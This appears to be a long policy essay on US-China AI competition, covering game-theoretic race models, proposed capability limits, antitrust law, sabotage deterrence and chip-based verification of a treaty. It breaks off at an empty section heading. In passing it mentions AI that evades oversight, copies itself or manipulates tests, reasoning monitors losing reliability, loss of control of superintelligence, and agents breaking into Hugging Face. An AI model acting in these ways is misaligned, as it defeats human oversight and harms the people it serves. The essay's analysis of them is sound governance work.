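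Concern about relative gains can turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races alone gets 2.5 and its rival gets 1, so by Grieco's formula racing alone is worth 2.5 + 1.5*k*. That exceeds 3, the payoff when both hold back, if *k* is more than one third. Two governments could agree completely about the danger of AI and still race because each wants to be ahead.

Restraint is also possible in the prisoner's dilemma if cheating is risky. Suppose both countries have promised restraint, and one considers racing in secret. With probability *d*, the rival catches it and starts racing too, so the cheater gets a payoff of 2. Otherwise the cheater gets 4. Cheating yields 2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) on average, which is no better than the 3 from keeping the promise when *d* is at least one half.

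### Why racing to superintelligence might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the racers' own assumptions, especially that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage.

On their account, a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. If AI improved gradually, other countries would see the danger coming and either keep up or intervene. But a sudden jump would also leave the developer the least time to learn to control its system, and a system that could defeat the world's armies could also defeat its owner's. The jump that makes the race seem necessary would therefore also make losing control more likely and more harmful.

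They also see only three ways to race without a serious risk that the rival attacks first. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there is nobody to race against. It might not know how far the project has progressed, though a project that needs enormous data centers is hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, in which case the race is so close that neither side has time for safety.

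In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, each country gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0 (these two payoffs seem to be swapped in the printed table). With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will also hold back. This is why they think an agreement could survive with quite imperfect verification.

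But the threshold depends on the payoffs, and another of their examples is much less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. To prefer restraint, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back.

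That answer would change if going ahead also carried a 15 percent chance of a war as bad as losing control. The combined risk would then be 23.5 percent, and stopping would be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their argument is persuasive to anyone who thinks superintelligence would be both decisive and hard to control, but much less so to a government that trusts its engineers to control it.

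### Which game the governments think they are in

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the choice in a similar way, but varies how bad the governments think a catastrophe would be. It assumes that a country that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither is very worried, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In some cases between these extremes, both want to pause together but fear pausing alone. In other cases, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it.

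American opponents of a slowdown fear that last outcome. After a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a path toward superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Alibaba's ambitions aren't a state program, but an American official can't easily rule out that they would become one.

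President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, fits the prisoner's dilemma, since it doesn't allow for a disaster that would also harm the winner. His worry in November that super intelligence "may be too super" fits the trust dilemma better. Two remarks are weak evidence of what a government believes, but they suggest that Washington hasn't decided which dilemma it faces.

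Chinese leaders may not think they are playing either game over superintelligence, which China's main AI strategy doesn't mention. If they expect AI to be an important industrial technology and little more, they have less reason to race for AI that would give them a decisive advantage. They also have less reason to make sacrifices for restraint, because they expect a smaller disaster.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds little room for a mutual pause today but expects more room as fear of losing control of AI rises. It cites American polls, including one in which 64 percent of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Voters' fears can change US policy, as they did over data centers. But a pause requires both governments to be worried, and American polls are little evidence of how Xi Jinping weighs the risk.

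### What each kind of restraint costs

The United States and China have options between racing and stopping completely. Some forms of restraint barely weaken either country's competitive position, while others greatly weaken only one country's.

| Measure | Cost to the country ahead | Cost to the country behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | Little, if the methods don't also make AI more capable | Little |
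| Shared red lines | Nothing, unless it wanted to cross them | Nothing, unless it wanted to cross them |
| The same percentage slowdown for both | Slower progress, but it stays ahead | Slower progress, and no chance to catch up by working faster |
| A common limit on capability | Its lead, once the rival reaches the limit too | Nothing until it reaches the limit |
| A halt | The chance to extend its lead | It stays behind, except for what it can copy |

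Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine what rivals could safely share. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the weaker side catch up, reveal secrets, or give one side a chance to hide a backdoor in the other's software. Safety research often risks making AI more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer and more useful. Telling a model to think step by step helps testers find the limits of its abilities, but also improves its performance on many tasks.

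Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification methods and common protocols are easier to share than computing infrastructure and tests of dangerous abilities. To test whether a model could attack the power grid, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak, but two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, and how to report one, without revealing secrets. In joint work on verification, one side could build in a way to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. These are reasoned judgments rather than results of a trial, but cooperation between researchers is already common. Since 2017, American scientists have written more AI safety papers with Chinese colleagues than with those of any other country.

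The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an unauthorized Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too. This was safe because early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

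Jeffrey Ding later compared this with other American attempts to share nuclear safety technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes his finding that sharing more complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and much trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Much AI safety work is probably complex in this way. Proving that a monitoring system catches a deceptive model may require showing the other side the model, whereas an engineer can describe a lock on paper. A good method could also help the rival deploy AI it had held back as too risky. Whether that is good or bad for Washington depends on whether it fears Chinese accidents more than Chinese competition.

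Rivals give up little by agreeing to red lines that neither wants to cross. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that governments that disagree about surveillance, censorship and military AI can still agree on avoiding catastrophe. Neither benefits from AI that copies itself without permission, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster. But such agreements may change little. In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that countries often comply with treaties because they promised little more than they would have done anyway.

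A conditional slowdown would require more of the governments, but only later. Wagman proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs appear. Her examples of warning signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more skillful attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in chip use. Waiting until a model can already escape control would be too late. Such an agreement is easy to sign because neither government has to slow down at first. But that delay also means each may be tempted to deny that a warning sign has appeared once stopping would hurt.

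Who loses ground depends on how the countries slow down. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries agree to cap AI capability at a certain level. American developers reach the cap first and wait. Chinese developers, working at their old pace, catch up seven months later, although they can't overtake without breaking the agreement. If both countries instead work at half speed, the capability gap stays the same, but China needs 14 months to cover it, or less if it copies American advances. The United States therefore has reason to prefer a speed limit and China a cap, even if both want AI to develop more slowly.

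A halt would be hardest on the country that is behind. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American plan for atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* contrasts that plan with the more successful Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty also froze an unequal position, but it promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up the bomb, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Beijing would presumably want something comparable for accepting second place in AI.

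### Proposals for a common limit

Most of the 2026 proposals come from people inside the AI companies. In July, employees argued for a slower pace in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. On November 22, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, suggested how developers might measure a common limit.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. For each token, meaning a word or part of a word, the model gives a probability to every possibility. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor of a perfectly predictable text would score 0. Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on the company's own code. The third column converts them into the probability that a model typically gave to the right token, assuming he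 used natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | New results in mathematics |
| Possible next models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Major abilities that he can't predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone exceeds it. One such requirement could be a replacement for today's monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in a model's written reasoning. He expects those monitors to become less reliable as models improve. He also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in initial training as soon as 2027, too quickly for safety research to keep up.

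He concedes several weaknesses. Developers test on different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and small improvements may mean large gains in ability as models approach it. Most seriously, perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after initial training, including the step-by-step reasoning behind much recent progress, so a developer at the limit could keep making its models far more capable without changing the score.

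PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also raised the problem of comparison, and that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is more favorable and considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a member of the testing organization METR, who thinks it is better than counting computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. That is an advantage over the thresholds in American law, which a better algorithm can undermine unnoticed. But outsiders have to take a developer's word for a model's perplexity, while they can count chips themselves.

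On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a system built to follow human intentions could be hard to control if people no longer understood what it was doing. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, with perplexity as one of the measures, and the limits could rise as safeguards improve. They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it, according to the Turkish news site Anews, and they asked other leading developers to commit to the same position.

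Altman and Brockman describe a trust dilemma between companies. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, OpenAI says it had to decide on its September pause without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to security incidents. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. If only American companies adopted it, they would lose ground to Chinese ones, which is the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

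### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

A slowdown agreed between companies might also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would wait longer and the three might be able to keep prices higher, so a court could treat the agreement as a cartel.

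Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Agreements between rivals to hold back also warrant suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department settled a case accusing the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution.

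Companies have more room to agree on how to test a model than on when to release it. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Each company can also announce its own policy, as Anthropic has done, provided the announcements aren't a disguised agreement. China's Anti-Monopoly Law similarly bars competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, with exceptions for some public purposes.

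The simplest solution is for governments to set the limit, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit and each imposed it through its own legislation, that would avoid most of the antitrust problem and bind companies that would never have volunteered.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

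If one country is close to building an AI far more powerful than anyone else's, its rival is in danger. The country could lose control of the AI, which would threaten the rival's survival, or keep control and use the AI to dominate the rival. The rival therefore has reason to disable the project before it succeeds, for example with a cyberattack on its data centers. Since both countries know this, neither dares to rush to build superintelligence. Like Katzke and Futerman, the three oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which they expect would typically lead to extreme escalation.

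Deterrence has one large advantage over an agreement: nobody has to sign anything. *Against racing to AGI* counts it among the promising alternatives to a race because it would slow both sides. But the paper also argues that threats are unlikely to stop progress permanently and could lead to military escalation. The danger would grow if developers made their projects hard to hack or sabotage, because the only remaining threat would be to attack data centers with bombs or missiles. A crisis could then easily become a war between nuclear powers.

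Katzke and Futerman point out a related problem with spying. If a country can't keep spies out of its AI project, its rival can steal the results and keep pace. If it keeps them out, the rival may decide that only an attack will stop the project. Better security, which a slowdown requires, could therefore make a standoff less stable.

MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is unmistakable. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike before anything had happened, based on its estimate of what a rival's model might soon do. Such estimates are poor even for models that anyone can buy. And if American AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese data center, the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for deliberate sabotage and respond in kind.

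Deterrence and agreements are compatible. Katzke and Futerman suggest that fear of a conflict might be enough to enforce a treaty. An agreed limit enforced this way would improve on MAIM, because each government would at least know in advance what the other considered intolerable.

### Whether a pact can do without trust

Wagman argues that a pact needs no trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and the consequences serious enough to make it unwise. The earlier illustration supports her view that verification needn't be perfect, since a one-in-two chance of detection was enough to make cheating unprofitable. She has experience with suspicious governments as a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering. Its members, including the United States and China, assess one another's laws and publicly list countries that fall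 short.

She still thinks restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. That confidence would come from checks, for example on chips and data centers, and not from belief in the rival's good character. The distinction is reasonable, and Cold War nuclear treaties depended on it.

The stronger objection is that a country might cheat so successfully, or leave the pact so suddenly, that its rival finds out too late. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a cheater who is caught falls back to 2. Suppose instead that it gains enough before being caught to end up with 2.5. The rival then needs at least a two-thirds chance of catching it to remove any advantage from cheating. If a caught cheater would still get 3, detection has to be certain. If it would get more than 3, cheating is better than complying even when detection is certain.

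A country could also leave a pact and resume work within days, because a halt to training doesn't remove its chips, engineers or existing models. Its rival could resume too, so a cheater's head start would be roughly the time it worked undetected. At the pace of recent years, three undetected months would be less than half of America's current lead over China. If AI had made research ten times as fast, those three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years at today's pace.

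The argument for a trust dilemma has a tension in it, because the sudden jump that makes a race so dangerous also makes it dangerous to detect cheating late. Katzke and Futerman answer that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would require huge new data centers, which the rival would notice well before the jump. This answer was stronger in 2024, when they wrote it, than it is now, because the companies trying to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools. They use the same data centers for both, so a country might be able to cheat without building anything new.

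Penalties are also a problem. Publicly listing an offender can frighten a small country that depends on foreign banks, but it would hardly frighten the United States or China. Washington could cut Chinese companies off from rented chips, Beijing could again restrict rare earths, and either could go back to racing. None of these would deter a government that believed it was weeks away from a decisive advantage. A pact without trust is therefore most plausible if its limits take effect well before that point, when a cheater would still need many months to gain a decisive advantage and the rival would have time to respond.

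## Checking an agreement through chips and data centers

If the United States and China agreed to limit how they train AI models, each would need evidence that the other was complying. A suspicious government wouldn't accept a developer's own reports, and *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, concludes that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight. Most proposals therefore begin with chips, which inspectors can count.

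### From a goal to a claim that someone can check

"Don't build AI that people can't control" is a sensible goal but would make a poor treaty clause, because two governments could argue indefinitely about whether a particular model violated it. Ideally, the governments would require each developer to show convincingly that its model was safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this requirement but finds the science of AI safety too undeveloped to support it, and uses limits on training compute as a stand-in.

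A checkable rule might be: no training run above 10²⁶ operations unless the developer has first run agreed safety tests on its previous model. Even this rule needs definitions. The governments would have to decide whether refinement after the initial training counts toward the total, which tests to use and who sees the results. They could then check four claims, based on a framework by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

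1. The developer trained its declared models in the way it describes.
2. The test results are genuine.
3. The known data centers did no large-scale AI work beyond what their owners declared.
4. Nobody has a hidden data center, or a scattered collection of chips, large enough to break the rule.

A cheater would look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations of each of the first three claims but only 30 percent of violations of the fourth, a cheater would build a hidden data center. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, a 30 percent chance of detection was too low to deter cheating.

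Even perfect checks can't make up for a badly chosen rule, and Baker and colleagues treat choosing the rule as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Why a large training run is hard to hide

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At the usual 40 percent of that speed, one chip running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, performs

0.4 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²¹ operations.

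A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 H100 chips, which would have cost roughly $900 million at 2025 prices. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 20 megawatts. Servers, networking and cooling would roughly double that to 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use on average.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider how small a data center foreign intelligence agencies could find. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They think data centers with 100,000 such chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The table applies these judgments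 to training runs of three sizes:

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Rough power draw | Could foreign intelligence find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Probably |
| 10²⁵ operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Uncertain |
| 10²⁴ operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Doubtful |

A developer could do the largest run with only 8,000 chips by spreading it over a year. Newer chips also do more work each, so about 13,000 of Nvidia's B200s could replace the 29,000 H100s. But these are still large numbers of chips, and frontier developers use more.

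Finding a data center doesn't reveal whether it is training a banned model or serving customers, though.

### Three approaches and how ready they are

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on November 24, 2026, and its Chinese and Western authors include Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

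Existing proposals fit these three labels fairly well. Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies provide oversight, training records that are hard to fake provide proof, and devices in chips or data centers provide infrastructure. Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: functions built into chips, devices on the cables between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think any one layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Weaker layers can also work in combination. If three layers each miss half of all violations, for unrelated reasons, together they miss only one in eight.

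| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns how many chips | Practical for new chips from monitored factories; older chips are harder to trace |
| Inspections and power meters | Whether the chips are there and how hard they are working | Inspections have long precedents; turning power readings into a count of operations needs research |
| Training records | What a developer did in a particular run | Researchers have tried early versions, but none is secure against a determined state |
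| Devices on network cables | Whether the traffic between chips matches the declared work | Engineers still have to develop and test suitable devices |
| Functions built into chips | What each chip has been doing | Some security features are common, but states could probably defeat them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything an insider knows | Available soon, but nobody knows how well they would work |
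| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Already in use, with uncertain reach |

### Registries, inspections and power meters

A registry would start at the chip factories. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make chips efficient enough for large-scale training. Monitors would record each chip's serial number and follow the chip through packaging, sale and installation. If chips disappeared, the last recorded holder would have to account for them. Inspectors would later choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

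A new registry wouldn't include the chips that companies had already bought. Governments could trace these through sales records, mandatory declarations and interviews with people who build data centers. But each government would mostly be searching its own territory, and the other would have to judge whether it had searched honestly. Foreign inspections and intelligence matter most for that judgment.

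Power meters can show whether a data center is doing more computing than its owner declared. Inspectors would estimate how much computing the center does from its electricity use and compare that with the declared work. If the declared work explained only 80 percent of the electricity, the owner would have to account for the rest. But small measurement errors matter when a country has many chips. For a country with a million H100s, a 3 percent error equals 30,000 chips, enough for the 100-day run above.

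### Training records that inspectors can check later

Shavit proposes a way for chips to keep evidence of what they have done. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the model, which changes as training proceeds. The evidence would accumulate in these steps:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software saves a snapshot of its piece of the model and computes a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the snapshot from the hash, but any change to the snapshot would produce a different hash.
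2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the whole model at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer has to provide a transcript that leads to that snapshot.
5. A computer that both sides trust repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks that the results roughly match. They can't match exactly, because small hardware variations add up.
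6. The same computer checks whether the run broke the rules.

Inspectors could use this method to enforce other rules, such as a ban on training a model on software exploits. They wouldn't have to see the data, because the trusted computer would have no outside connection and would report only whether the run had passed.

Inspectors would need to check few chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 29,000 of them in a banned run. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of the 29,000 will hold evidence after a month, or 2.8 percent of all the country's chips. The chance that inspectors miss all of these when they check *s* chips is (1 − 0.028)ˢ, which falls below 10 percent at 82 chips. The calculation counts only snapshots saved after the run passed the legal limit, since earlier ones look the same as those from a legal run. Shavit therefore promises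 to catch only runs that reach at least twice the limit, though inspectors can compensate by setting their own threshold lower.

Catching smaller banned training runs requires far more inspections. With ten million H100s in the world, Shavit's figures imply about 6,000 checks a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, but 2.4 million to catch one as small as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For a run of about 10²⁵ operations on somewhat faster chips, he estimates that 232 inspectors could do the work if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

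The proof is the weak point, because researchers have fooled earlier versions of the test with false transcripts, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. Inspectors do have an advantage, since a developer must commit to a transcript before learning which tests the inspectors will use. Shavit also knows no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

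### Devices in and around the chips

Chips could also report on their own work. Baker and colleagues think this would give inspectors the clearest view but would create severe security problems. Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip contains a backdoor, and American officials might suspect that its Chinese owner has tampered with it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 CNAS estimate that reporting functions able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress.

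A separate device on the cables between chips avoids some of this distrust, because engineers from both countries can take it apart before installing it. It would copy the data that chips exchange, and a trusted computer would compare this traffic with the declared work. Some versions would work with existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, argues that a similar combination of special-purpose devices in ordinary data centers and one data center verified by both sides is workable. The report is pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices because such rules face severe political obstacles.

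Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written by a group building verification tools, gives examples of claims the tools could check, such as whether a set of chips is running a model that has passed certain tests. Some tools suit only one kind of claim, and engineers can't finish the tools until someone chooses the rules, so the group is asking companies and governments which claims matter most.

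The best-developed political proposal is to check where a chip is rather than what it computes. A computer at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers away, because the signal can't make the round trip faster than light. A slower reply is only weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because networks also cause delays.

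The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require American companies to check where their advanced chips are. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the approved version wouldn't force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as possible ways to check a chip's location.

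The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. The company has a commercial reason to express doubts publicly without revealing what it can do, but the congressman also has a reason to make the bill sound practical. A trial on a few thousand chips would be better evidence of whether the requirements are feasible than either statement.

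### Insiders and spies

A large secret project needs many people, any of whom might report it. If 500 people know about it and each has a half-percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. With 50 people it is 22 percent. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so intelligence agencies could notice if many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs.

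The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a government can choose loyal staff and threaten their families. After joining a ban on biological weapons that took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments didn't learn the program's true scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Whistleblowers are therefore a useful extra check, but an agreement shouldn't rely mainly on them, especially if violations must be detected within months.

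Rewards for reporting violations might help. In May 2026, the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on the bill. A treaty could offer similar rewards, but someone who exposed a secret government project would also need a safe way out of the country.

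The US and Chinese governments already spy on each other, and they need no one's permission to do it. But what they learn is hard to use, because other countries have little reason to believe an accusation without seeing the evidence, and showing the evidence may expose its source.

### A draft treaty with very low limits

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written a full agreement that would stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. The two countries would form its executive council, and each would have a veto. The agreement follows an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which took principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

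| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with prior approval, monitoring and only approved techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |

A developer seeking approval for a medium-sized training run would have to show all its code and data to the coalition's technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and consent in writing.

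Within 120 days, every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Monitors would also watch the chip factories. The coalition could respond to violations by imposing sanctions or, eventually, disrupting the offending project.

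These limits are very low. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, including DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times that number. People could keep using these models but not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model and better algorithms will get more out of each operation.

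Such a low limit leaves room for errors in enforcement. Foreign intelligence might well miss 290 chips, which are enough to reach the limit in 100 days, but a cheater who barely exceeded it would gain only a model much like those already available. Getting the benefit of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take a hundred times as much computing and a much more visible data center. The drawback is that the low limit would also prohibit a lot of useful AI.

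Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up America's lead, cost the industry money and risk exposing secrets, and that there is no political will for it. They propose working toward it in stages, starting with transparency measures. Washington and Beijing could adopt the inspections and chip lists with a much higher limit, which would be easier to check and would interfere with far fewer developers.

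### What could outgrow a compute limit

Better algorithms are the most predictable threat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 360 in four years, and the hundredfold margin for error in the MIRI draft would run out soon after that. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

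The coalition could keep lowering its limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and faster AI chips. This is its most doubtful provision, because a few people can develop an idea with modest equipment, and inspectors can't count ideas as they can chips. The American government has restricted nuclear weapons research since 1946, but that field never had a worldwide community that published its methods freely, as AI research does.

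Another difficulty is that developers increasingly improve models by running them. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the model's own attempts at tasks. If SemiAnalysis's projection is right, a limit that covered initial training but not later refinement would soon leave out most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing. The MIRI draft does limit this refinement, but a finished model can also do AI research without further training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously good enough at such research to matter. Thirteen months later, Amodei said AI was drastically speeding up AI development.

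Monitors would then have to know what a model was being used for, as well as whether someone was training it. For now, they could separate training from answering questions by restricting the connections between chips, since training needs much faster ones. That would help less if researchers learned to train large models across many small, slowly connected sites. Baker and colleagues sensibly count all the chips that one organization controls as a single cluster, wherever they are, but this doesn't make small sites easier to find.

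Governments may also refuse inspections to protect their secrets. Hashes and trusted computers can protect a company's data, but an inspector in the building may still learn how the company cools its servers or who its customers are. Military data centers are even harder to inspect. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive checks there, which makes the agreement easier to sign but weakens it where each government would most suspect the other of cheating.

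### What nuclear inspections show

Rivals have allowed foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities under nuclear agreements. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory around the clock, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

The precedent is weaker for an agreement between the United States and China. The IAEA mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't build them. As recognized nuclear powers, the United States and China don't have to accept its inspections, though each has opened some civilian sites. China has never let foreign inspectors count its warheads, but it has accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests the IAEA's work with Chinese nuclear regulators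 as a model for AI.

Nuclear materials are also easier to check than computing. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, and the particles show how far the enrichment went. A chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as before. Shavit's snapshots would create similar evidence, but only on chips that run the right software.

Inspections of declared sites can miss hidden ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed regular inspections of its declared facilities while running a secret weapons program, partly in other buildings at the same complex. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. The MIRI draft includes another remedy, the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which let one country demand access to a suspicious site in another. In the convention's first 25 years, no country requested one. Challenge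 inspections won't deter much if governments are too cautious to request them, so routine random inspections may be more valuable.

### Chips that outsiders can't count

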